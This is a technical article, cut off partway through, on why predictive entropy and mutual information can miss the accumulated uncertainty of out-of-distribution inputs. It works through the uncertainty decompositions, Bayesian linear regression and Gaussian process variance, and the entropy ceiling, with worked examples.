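# Why Predictive Entropy and Mutual Information Can Miss the Accumulated Uncertainty of Out-of-Distribution Inputs

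## How a classifier's uncertainty about an unfamiliar input is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting inputs unlike the data from which a machine-learning model learned. Classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, show why this is needed. A network that learned to tell cats from dogs will also label a photograph of a fox "cat" or "dog", because it has no other classes. Researchers call the fox an out-of-distribution (OOD) input and an ordinary cat or dog picture an in-distribution (ID) input. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) also counts a dog breed missing from the training pictures as OOD. Such "near" OOD inputs are much harder to detect than "far" ones.

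A detector usually consists of a scoring function $s(x)$, which turns an input $x$ into a single number, and a threshold $\lambda$. It flags the input as OOD if $s(x) \geq \lambda$ and accepts it as familiar otherwise. A second classifier trained on examples of OOD data could supply the score, but Valdenegro-Toro warns that this generalises badly, since the inputs a training set leaves out are practically endless. The original classifier's own uncertainty is an appealing alternative because it needs no OOD examples.

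### Grading a score

Researchers usually compare uncertainty scores using two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ID input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means OOD inputs tend to get lower uncertainty scores than ID inputs. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

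AUROC and FPR95 can disagree sharply. Suppose 90% of OOD inputs score above every ID input and the other 10% score below every ID input. AUROC is 0.90 and FPR95 is 10%. Now suppose instead that 10% of ID inputs are ambiguous and score above every OOD input, while the other 90% score below every OOD input. AUROC is still 0.90, but the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs falls among the ambiguous ones, above every OOD input, so FPR95 is 100%. A score that is high for ambiguous but familiar inputs can therefore have a good AUROC and a very poor FPR95.

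Papers also differ on which class they call positive. Valdenegro-Toro labels OOD inputs 1, so an undetected OOD input is a false negative. The name FPR95 comes from the opposite convention, in which ID inputs are positive and the same miss is a false positive. Some papers that treat OOD inputs as positive therefore report this quantity as a false-negative rate. Swapping the labels and reversing the score together leaves AUROC unchanged, but doing only one turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

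### Why a single softmax output is not enough

The last layer of a classification network produces one unbounded number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. People read these numbers as class probabilities. When the probabilities are nearly equal, they express one of two kinds of uncertainty.

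Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels and remains even when the right model is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, so more information can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each meaning a probability of one half, as they would for the two sides of the coin. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but the result of the toss stays uncertain until the coin lands. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to identify the kind of uncertainty.

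The softmax output also does not reliably become flat when the network is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two ImageNet test photographs that the network EfficientNet misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83.14% confidence and the other as a stone wall with 87.63%. A trained network has one setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Many other settings might have fitted the training data about as well and given quite different answers here, but the single output does not reflect them.

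The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly once a second feature is added, which removes uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore best understood as irreducible for a given choice of inputs and models.

### Where the set of models comes from

To see the doubt about the model, one needs several plausible models. The Bayesian approach starts with a prior distribution over the weights $w$ and uses the training data $D$ to turn it into a posterior distribution $p(w \mid D)$, which gives more weight to settings that explain the data well. The prediction for a new input averages over all of them:

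$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Practitioners can't compute this integral exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it with an average over $M$ models. We call these models posterior samples, whether they come from an actual Bayesian posterior or from separate training runs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the ways of getting them, four of which matter most here.

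The most direct method is a deep ensemble, which trains the same network $M$ times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights, and keeps all the results. Ensembles commonly have five members, which takes five times the compute of one network. Monte Carlo dropout takes far less. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's hidden units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time, so each pass through the network uses a different random sub-network and counts as one sample.

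Variational inference replaces each weight with a Gaussian distribution that has its own mean and variance, which doubles the number of parameters. Training adjusts these distributions to approximate the posterior over the weights, and predictions are made with weights drawn from them. The Laplace approximation is applied after ordinary training. It centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss function there. In practice the Gaussian often covers only the last layer, which leaves out any uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers extract.

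Some of these sets of models are more varied than others. Ensemble members that start from different random weights tend to reach distinct solutions. Dropout, the usual forms of variational inference and the Laplace approximation all stay close to a single solution, so they tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles highest of the four for OOD detection, dropout and variational inference in the middle, and last-layer Laplace near the simple baseline of using the largest softmax probability. These ratings are rough because they pool studies with different networks and datasets. The choice of method still matters because an uncertainty formula can only measure disagreement that is present among the models.

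### Three entropies and an identity

For a given input, each of the $M$ models returns a vector of class probabilities, $p_m = (p_{m1}, \dots, p_{mK})$ for $K$ classes. These vectors form the second-order distribution, a distribution over probability distributions. With two classes, each model's prediction can be drawn as a dot on a line from 0 to 1, marking its probability for class 1. A tight cluster of dots means that the models agree, wherever on the line it lies. Dots near either end represent confident individual predictions, and dots near the middle represent predictions that the label is noisy.

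Most detection work compresses this picture with Shannon entropy, which Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe as the degree of uniformity in a distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of $\log_2 K$ for $K$ classes when they are all equally probable. The maximum is 1 bit for two classes and about 3.32 bits for ten.

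Write $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$ for the averaged prediction. The three standard measures are then

$$\text{predictive entropy} = H(\bar p),$$

$$\text{expected entropy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

$$\text{mutual information} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

Predictive entropy serves as the measure of total uncertainty. Expected entropy serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty, on the following reasoning. Fix one model, and all doubt about which model is right disappears; whatever entropy its prediction still has must be label noise, as that model estimates it. Since nobody knows which model to fix, one averages over all of them. Mutual information takes what is left over as epistemic uncertainty. Rearranged, the definitions give the identity on which this whole approach rests:

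$$\text{predictive entropy} = \text{expected entropy} + \text{mutual information}.$$

As it stands this is true by definition. It has content because the leftover term is also a measure of disagreement in its own right:

$$\text{mutual information} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{mk}\log_2\frac{p_{mk}}{\bar p_k}.$$

This follows from splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two terms. The $\log_2 p_{mk}$ part sums to minus the expected entropy. In the $\log_2 \bar p_k$ part, averaging $p_{mk}$ over the models gives $\bar p_k$, which leaves the predictive entropy. For each model, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's own prediction lies from the averaged one. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so mutual information is zero exactly when all models give the same probabilities. Mutual information cannot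 exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy is never negative.

Take two models and two classes. One model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.5.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.88 |

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, 0.88 bits. Expected entropy is the mean of 0.47 and 1.00, or 0.73 bits. Mutual information is the difference, 0.15 bits. The divergence formula gives the same value, since the two models' predictions diverge from the average by 0.17 and 0.13 bits, with a mean of 0.15. Under the identity, about five sixths of the total therefore counts as label noise, even though one model's prediction is nearly certain and the other's is evenly split.

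### How mutual information became a detection score

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) introduced the mutual information score for a different problem, active learning, where an algorithm chooses which inputs a person should label next. The best input is the one whose label is expected to most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the model's parameters. Computing this reduction directly requires estimating entropies in a very high-dimensional space and updating the posterior for every candidate input and every possible label. But the expected reduction equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is symmetric, so one can compute it from label entropies instead, as predictive entropy minus expected entropy, without any trial updates.

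Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It selects inputs on which the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident. Predictive entropy alone is poor at finding these inputs because it keeps selecting ones near the border between classes, where labels are noisy and another label adds little information.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues used the same difference as a general measure of epistemic uncertainty. They worked on regression, the prediction of a continuous quantity, and split the variance of the prediction in the same way as its entropy. In one test, they drew 750 training points, mostly in three clusters, with noise that varied with the input. The epistemic part of the entropy rose where data were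 scarce, but the total entropy did not single out those regions because it also depended on the noise.

Measures that show where training data are scarce can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) applied them this way to image classifiers, using models sampled with dropout. The targets were adversarial examples, images with small deliberate changes that cause a confident error. The working hypothesis was that such images lie away from the region that natural images occupy, so both predictive entropy and mutual information should rise on them. However, predictive entropy also rises on familiar but ambiguous images, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, which causes false alarms. Mutual information should stay low on that digit because the sampled models agree that it is ambiguous.

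Smith and Gal tested this by blending pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Blending the raw pixels gives images that look like no real digit, while blending inside a network that has learned to generate digits gives plausible in-between ones. Entropy was high for both, but mutual information peaked on the pixel blends and stayed roughly flat along the plausible ones, as the argument predicts. They also tested how well each measure separated adversarial images from the rest on photographs of cats and dogs, using three attack methods at two strengths each. Mutual information reached AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.73, compared with 0.05 to 0.48 for the predictive entropy of the same dropout network.

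That gap probably overstates how well mutual information works as a general OOD score. An attack lowers predictive entropy by raising the probability of a wrong class, but a picture of a fox or a new breed of dog isn't designed to do that. On an easier and more ordinary test, Valdenegro-Toro trained a dropout network on handwritten digits, used pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs, and got an AUROC of 0.97 from entropy, although a few items of clothing still received very low scores. Smith and Gal's maps of the digit network also show large regions far from any training data where predictive entropy is high and mutual information is low. In other regions the network was confident about nonsense images. A small ensemble of dropout networks removed some of this overconfidence, which suggests that the problem lies in the models rather than the formula.

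An unfamiliar input can give several reasons for doubt at once. Its label may be noisy, and the models may disagree about it, possibly on many separate features. A score that reflects accumulated uncertainty should grow with each added reason, as predictive variance does in Bayesian regression. Wimmer and colleagues, among others, dispute that predictive entropy and mutual information behave this way in classification, though the plus sign in the entropy identity makes it easy to assume that they do.

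## Derivation: why predictive variance adds up in Bayesian regression

Regression models predict a quantity, such as a price or a temperature, and the usual measure of their uncertainty is the variance of the prediction. Like predictive entropy, this variance splits into label noise and disagreement between models. Unlike the parts of entropy, each part of the variance can grow without limiting how large the other can be.

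### The law of total variance

Take one input $x$ and draw a model $w$ from the posterior. The model predicts a mean $\mu_w$ for the label and a noise variance $\sigma_w^2$ around it. Write $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means over all models. The label's distance from $\bar\mu$ then has two parts:

$$y - \bar\mu = (y - \mu_w) + (\mu_w - \bar\mu).$$

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, $2(y-\mu_w)(\mu_w-\bar\mu)$. For any single model, $y-\mu_w$ averages to zero because $\mu_w$ is that model's own mean, while $\mu_w-\bar\mu$ is a constant. The cross term therefore vanishes on average, which leaves the law of total variance:

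$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_w[\sigma_w^2] + \mathrm{Var}_w(\mu_w).$$

The average noise variance measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means measures epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that for an ensemble of $M$ networks, the first is the mean of the members' variances and the second is the variance of their means.

Suppose two models predict means of 2 and 4, each with a noise variance of 1. The variance of the means is 1, so the total variance is 2. If the means move apart to 0 and 6, their variance becomes 9 and the total becomes 10. If the noise variance then rises from 1 to 5, the total becomes 14 and the variance of the means is still 9. Neither term limits the other, because a model's mean can take any value, however noisy the label is. With $K$ classes, by contrast, the sum of expected entropy and mutual information cannot exceed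 $\log_2 K$ bits.

The derivation doesn't require Gaussian distributions. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression (2025)* points out that the split of predictive variance holds for any joint posterior over the mean and the noise level, if the variances are finite. But the estimates used in the split can still be inaccurate. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the standard training objective for networks that predict their own noise variance gives too little weight to regions where the fit is poor.

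The epistemic term measures only disagreement about means, a limitation that Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025) identify in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*. If two models both predict a mean of 3, but one gives a noise variance of 1 and the other 9, the epistemic variance is zero. The total variance is 5, all of it counted as label noise, even though the models disagree about how noisy the label is.

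### The formula for a linear model

Bayesian linear regression is simple enough to show exactly where the disagreement comes from. The model is

$$y = \phi(x)^\top w + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of features computed from the input and $w$ holds one weight per feature. The features can be curved functions of $x$, such as $x^2$, because the model only has to be linear in the weights. The derivation below follows the chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes.

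Give the weights a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_p$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the $N$ training labels gives

$$p(w \mid D) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_n - \phi(x_n)^\top w\big)^2 - \frac12 w^\top \Sigma_p^{-1} w\Big).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is also Gaussian. Collecting the terms that are quadratic in $w$ gives the inverse of its covariance $\Sigma$:

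$$\Sigma^{-1} = \Sigma_p^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top.$$

Each observation makes the weights more certain along its own feature vector. For a new input, the models' means are $\phi(x)^\top w$, a weighted sum of Gaussian variables whose variance is $\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$. The noise variance is the same for every model, so the law of total variance becomes

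$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \sigma^2 + \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x).$$

### One contribution from each direction

The term $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ is itself a sum. Errors in two weights can partly cancel, so the features taken one at a time don't always make separate contributions. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ do. These are perpendicular directions $u_j$ in feature space along which the posterior errors are uncorrelated, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, the posterior variance in that direction. Writing $\Sigma = \sum_j \lambda_j u_j u_j^\top$ gives

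$$\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x) = \sum_j \lambda_j \big(u_j^\top \phi(x)\big)^2.$$

Every term is a variance times a square, so none can be negative. A direction contributes a lot when the training data constrain it poorly (a large $\lambda_j$) and the new input extends far along it. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 and an input has ten unfamiliar directions, each contributing 0.2. Each contribution is smaller than the noise variance, but together they add 2.0. Doubling the feature vector's magnitude quadruples every term, so disagreement grows with the square of that magnitude.

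A small example makes this concrete. Let the features be $(1, x)$, so that the weights are the intercept and slope of a straight line, and give each weight a prior variance of 1. The noise variance is 0.25, and there are two observations at $x=-1$ and two at $x=1$. The sum of $\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

because the positive and negative values of $x$ cancel off the diagonal. Dividing by 0.25 turns each 4 into 16, and the prior adds 1. $\Sigma$ is therefore diagonal with entries $1/17$, and the predictive variance is $0.25 + (1 + x^2)/17$.

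| Input | Noise | From the intercept | From the slope | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.31 |
| $x=1$ | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| $x=10$ | 0.25 | 0.06 | 5.88 | 6.19 |

At $x=10$, a small uncertainty about the slope is the main source of uncertainty in the prediction. Disagreement becomes larger than noise at about $x=1.8$, not far outside the data.

*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression (2026)*, a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, proves a version of this growth for neural networks with a Bayesian last layer, where the earlier layers compute $\phi$. The proof assumes that the features preserve distances: inputs a distance $d$ apart must have feature vectors at least $c_1 d$ apart, for some positive constant $c_1$. If $R$ is the length of the longest training feature vector, an input at distance $d$ from the nearest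 training input has a feature vector at least $c_1 d - R$ long. Once $c_1 d$ exceeds $R$, this gives

$$\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x) \geq \lambda_{\min}(c_1 d - R)^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. In the straight-line example, $c_1$ is 1 and $R$ is $\sqrt 2$, so the bound at $x=10$ is 3.4, compared with an actual value of 5.94. The bound guarantees nothing for inputs closer than $R/c_1$, which is where near OOD inputs may well lie.

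More data reduce the epistemic term. On a WeChat dataset of short-video viewing, the same paper found that average epistemic uncertainty was highest for users with fewer than 20 recorded interactions and fell as their histories grew. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning (2025)* states that the predictive variance of linear models shrinks to $\sigma^2$ as the amount of data grows without limit. This can happen even far from the data. With 4,000 observations instead of four, still split between $x=-1$ and $x=1$, the total variance at $x=10$ is only 0.256. The slope is now estimated almost exactly, and because the model assumes a straight line everywhere, its variance doesn't account for the possibility that the relationship is no longer linear at $x=10$.

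### How the features and the prior change the answer

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish uncertainty about which model in a chosen family is best from uncertainty about whether the family is right. The formula covers only the first kind, so changing the family can greatly change the answer.

If its only feature is 1, the model can learn only a constant, and the same four observations give a variance of 0.31 everywhere, including at $x=10$. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning (2021)* describes low uncertainty far from the data as a typical sign that a linear model is not flexible enough.

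Adding a feature has the opposite effect. With $(1, x, x^2)$, the variance at $x=10$ rises from 6.19 to about 5,061. All four observations have $x^2=1$, so they constrain only the sum of the intercept and the $x^2$ weight. The difference between the two keeps its prior variance of 2 (1 from each weight). At $x=10$, uncertainty about this difference contributes about 4,900 to the variance, and halving the prior variance would halve that contribution. Almost all of the variance at $x=10$ therefore comes from the prior.

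Some features reverse the effect. Suppose the two features are bell curves of height 1 centred on $x=-1$ and $x=1$. Both are practically zero at $x=10$, and so is $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, which makes the total 0.25, lower than at the training inputs. The relevance vector machine is a regression method that keeps only a few such basis functions. In *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* (2005), Rasmussen and Quiñonero Candela showed that its predictive uncertainty shrinks as inputs move away from the training cases. They found the same problem with basis functions that are not localised.

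### Levelling off in a Gaussian process

Accumulated uncertainty need not be unbounded. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the prior covariance between the values at two inputs. Bayesian linear regression is the special case $k(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top\Sigma_p\phi(x')$. The posterior variance of the function at a new input $x$ is

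$$k(x,x) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of training inputs and $k_*$ those between the new input and each training input. The prior variance comes first, and the data then remove some of it.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

$$k(x,x') = s^2\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

The prior variance is $s^2$ at every input, and the length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the covariance fades with distance. Far from the data, every entry of $k_*$ is close to zero, so almost nothing is subtracted from the prior variance and the variance of the function approaches $s^2$. With $s^2=\ell=1$ and the same four observations, the total variance including noise is 1.23 at $x=3$ and 1.25 at $x=10$ and beyond.

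| Model | $x=0$ | $x=1$ | $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Straight line | 0.31 | 0.37 | 6.19 |
| Quadratic | 0.77 | 0.37 | 5,061 |
| Two bell curves as features | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian process, RBF kernel | 0.67 | 0.36 | 1.25 |

A bell curve gives opposite results when used as a feature and as a kernel. With two bell-shaped features, the model has almost no epistemic uncertainty at $x=10$. *Regression* shows that the RBF kernel is equivalent to a linear model with infinitely many basis functions, so even far from the training data there are basis functions whose weights the data hasn't constrained. The RBF model's variance levels off far from the data, but this does little harm to OOD detection because inputs at $x=10$ and $x=100$ both score well above the training inputs. Label noise still adds in full, so if it rose by 0.5 at $x=10$, the total variance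 would rise by 0.5 to 1.75.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe the RBF variance as roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training inputs. That is close to what an OOD detector needs, though they expect the resemblance to weaken badly when inputs have many dimensions. The resemblance also depends on the kernel. Very wide Bayesian neural networks behave like Gaussian processes, but the kernel for the common ReLU activation has a prior variance that changes with the input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear link between its covariances and distance. Even with exact Bayesian inference, the ReLU kernel's uncertainty followed the training data less well than the RBF kernel's.

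In another experiment, on data with a repeating pattern, a periodic kernel predicted better than an RBF kernel but was worse at detecting OOD inputs. Its mean squared test error was 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel, although the error bars were wide. The periodic kernel extends the pattern fitted in one stretch to every repetition, so its predictive uncertainty can be low far from any training input. If the pattern does continue, the low uncertainty score correctly reflects a reliable prediction, even though the input is OOD.

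### When the features hide the difference

The effect can also disappear when a neural network learns the features, because the variance depends on the input only through $\phi(x)$. If the network maps an unfamiliar image and a familiar one to the same feature vector, both get the same variance, however good the posterior over the last layer is.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, call this feature collapse. They studied Gaussian processes placed on top of neural network features and showed that the usual training objective encourages the problem. Part of the objective penalises the determinant of the kernel matrix, and moving feature vectors closer together makes this determinant smaller. Their remedy limits how much the network can shrink or stretch distances between inputs, much like the condition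 in the Google bound.

They tested two such models, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, with pictures of house numbers (SVHN) as the OOD inputs. One model, SV-DKL, had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. The other, GPDNN, had an AUROC of 0.876 without it and 0.958 with it. Classification accuracy differed much less, at about 94% without the constraint and 96% with it, so the unconstrained models' poor OOD detection wasn't apparent from their accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect, because the unconstrained models also used a different network architecture (VGG-19 instead of a Wide ResNet).

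### Why the observed labels do not matter

The formula for $\Sigma$ contains the training inputs, the noise variance and the prior, but not the training labels. If the noise variance and prior are fixed, two observations at $x=1$ have the same effect on the variance whether their labels are 1 and 1.1 or 1 and 50.

One can therefore compute how much an observation will reduce the predictive variance before making it, which is useful for planning. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty (2023)* gives the exact reduction from each training point and shows that it is never negative. In the straight-line example, removing one of the observations at $x=1$ would raise the variance at $x=10$ from 6.19 to 9.35.

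It is also a weakness, because the error bars stay as narrow as before even when the labels at the same input are 1 and 50, which is wildly implausible with a noise variance of 0.25. *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials (2016)*, which applies Gaussian processes to molecular simulation, therefore treats the variance only as a sign of how well the training data cover a region. It warns that setting the noise too low causes overfitting, which makes the variance near the training points very small.

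In practice, people usually fit the noise level and kernel settings to the labels, so the labels affect the variance indirectly. The fitted noise level can still be far off if the length-scale is wrong. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the length-scale at 0.3 and fitted the other settings, the estimated noise standard deviation was 0.00005. When they fixed it at 3, the estimate was 0.89.

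### The same regression measured in entropy

Predictive variance and predictive entropy both split into a sum of terms. *Subjective Risk Decomposition (2026)* proves that the two identities are cases of a generalised law of total variance and differ in how they measure spread. Applying both to the same linear model shows how much the choice of measure matters.

For Bayesian linear regression, *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning (2025)* derives the epistemic part of the entropy, which is the mutual information. In bits, it is

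$$\frac12\log_2\Big(1 + \frac{\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Mutual information grows only logarithmically with the ratio of disagreement to noise. In the straight-line example, it is 0.15 bits at $x=0$ and 2.32 bits at $x=10$. If the label noise had a variance of 25 at $x=10$ alone, mutual information there would drop to 0.15 bits, the same as at $x=0$, although the variance of the models' means would still be 101 times as large. The total predictive variance at $x=10$ would rise to 30.9.

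In Bayesian regression, the predictive distribution is Gaussian, so its entropy is $\frac12\log_2(2\pi e\,v)$, where $v$ is the total variance. Quadrupling the variance adds only one bit, but entropy always rises with variance, so the two rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. A classifier loses this guarantee when it passes $\phi(x)^\top w$ through a sigmoid, which compresses every value into the range from 0 to 1.

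## Derivation: what the entropy of an averaged prediction leaves out

Two inputs with the same averaged prediction have the same predictive entropy, however much the models disagree on each input. Disagreement raises the entropy only if it moves the average towards an even split between the classes. In a classifier it often does, but the effect is limited, and far from the training data the entropy can fall while disagreement between the models' logits keeps growing.

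### Three ensembles with the same average

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier consists of two models whose probabilities for "cat" average 0.5. The two models might both give 0.5, or they might give 0.9 and 0.1, or even 1 and 0.

| Probabilities for "cat" | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
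| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Predictive entropy is 1 bit in every row because the averaged prediction is always an even split. The entropy identity still holds, but the averaged prediction alone determines the total, so any extra disagreement replaces an equal amount of label noise rather than adding to it, as it would in regression.

The logarithm in the entropy formula isn't to blame. If the label is coded as 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the law of total variance gives

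$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

For the three ensembles, the noise term is 0.25, 0.09 and 0, and the disagreement term is 0, 0.16 and 0.25. The total is 0.25 each time. A classifier's probability determines both its mean and its noise variance. As two models' probabilities move apart from 0.5, both models therefore become more confident, and the noise term falls by as much as the disagreement term rises.

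### Spreading the predictions

Wimmer and colleagues turn this into a formal objection by listing properties that a measure of total uncertainty should have. One property concerns mean-preserving spreads, which shift each prediction by a random amount that averages to zero, so the predictions scatter more widely around the same mean. The weak version requires that total uncertainty not fall under such a spread, and the strict version requires that it rise. They state in Proposition 1 that predictive entropy violates the strict version. It does so because it depends only on the mean prediction, which the spread doesn't change.

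Wimmer and colleagues illustrate the point with two second-order distributions. One is uniform, so every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and people often use it to represent complete ignorance. The other puts half its weight on probability 0 and half on probability 1, which represents knowing that the label is fully determined but not which label it is. Both have a mean of 0.5, so both have a predictive entropy of 1 bit. A uniform distribution between 0.45 and 0.85 has a mean of 0.65 and a lower predictive entropy of 0.93 bits, although they argue that it represents less knowledge than the two-point distribution.

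Their examples and axioms conflict. The two-point distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the uniform one. We get it by replacing each model that assigns probability $p$ to class 1 with one that is certain of class 1 with probability $p$ and certain of class 0 otherwise. The strict property would then require the two-point distribution to have higher total uncertainty. But they also require total uncertainty to be greatest for the uniform distribution, so no measure can satisfy both requirements. If the strict property is weakened to allow equality, the two distributions must have the same total uncertainty, as they do under predictive entropy.

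Proposition 1 is therefore correct. It shows that predictive entropy doesn't depend on the spread of the probabilities around their mean, which matters if that spread is the main sign that an input is unfamiliar. But it doesn't show that predictive entropy is a bad measure of total uncertainty in every sense.

### The ceiling

With $K$ classes, predictive entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 K$ bits. To see why, compare a prediction $p$ with the uniform one, which gives every class $1/K$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

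$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{1/K} = \log_2 K - H(p).$$

A divergence is never negative, so $H(p)\leq\log_2 K$. Even with a thousand classes, the limit is 9.97 bits. Once the averaged prediction is uniform, further sources of uncertainty cannot raise its entropy.

Ambiguous familiar inputs can therefore get the maximum score from a detector, leaving no higher score for unfamiliar inputs. If 6% of ID inputs in a two-class problem have an averaged prediction of exactly 0.5, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs must lie above 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. FPR95 is then 100%, whatever the models predict on unfamiliar inputs.

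Small ensembles have a second limit, because mutual information can be at most $\log_2 M$. Since $\bar p_k$ is the average of $M$ non-negative numbers, no single model's $p_{mk}$ can be more than $M$ times as large, so the ratio in the divergence formula for mutual information is at most $M$. If five networks in a ten-class problem are each certain of a different class, their predictive entropy is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. Five networks that all spread their probability evenly over the ten classes have the maximum predictive entropy of 3.32 bits, which five networks cannot reach through disagreement alone.

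### How disagreement between logits reaches the score

Predictive entropy often responds to disagreement between models. The models' probabilities rarely move apart symmetrically, because the models compute logits first. With two classes, the sigmoid function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns a single logit $a$ into the probability of class 1. The sigmoid is steep near $a=0$ and flat far from it.

Suppose two models have logits that average 2. If both logits are 2, both probabilities are 0.88 and the predictive entropy is 0.53 bits. If the logits are 0 and 4, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, and the predictive entropy rises to 0.83 bits. With logits of −2 and 6, the average probability is 0.56 and the entropy is 0.99 bits. The model whose logit rises gains little probability because it is already on the flat part of the sigmoid curve, while the other loses a lot. Spreading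 the logits apart therefore moves the average probability towards 0.5.

For many models whose logits follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, a standard formula estimates the averaged probability. It is known as the MacKay or probit approximation, and Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, set out its derivation. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which is also an S-shaped curve. Its slope at zero matches that of the sigmoid when its input is scaled by $\lambda=\sqrt{\pi/8}$, so

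$$\sigma(a)\approx\Phi(\lambda a).$$

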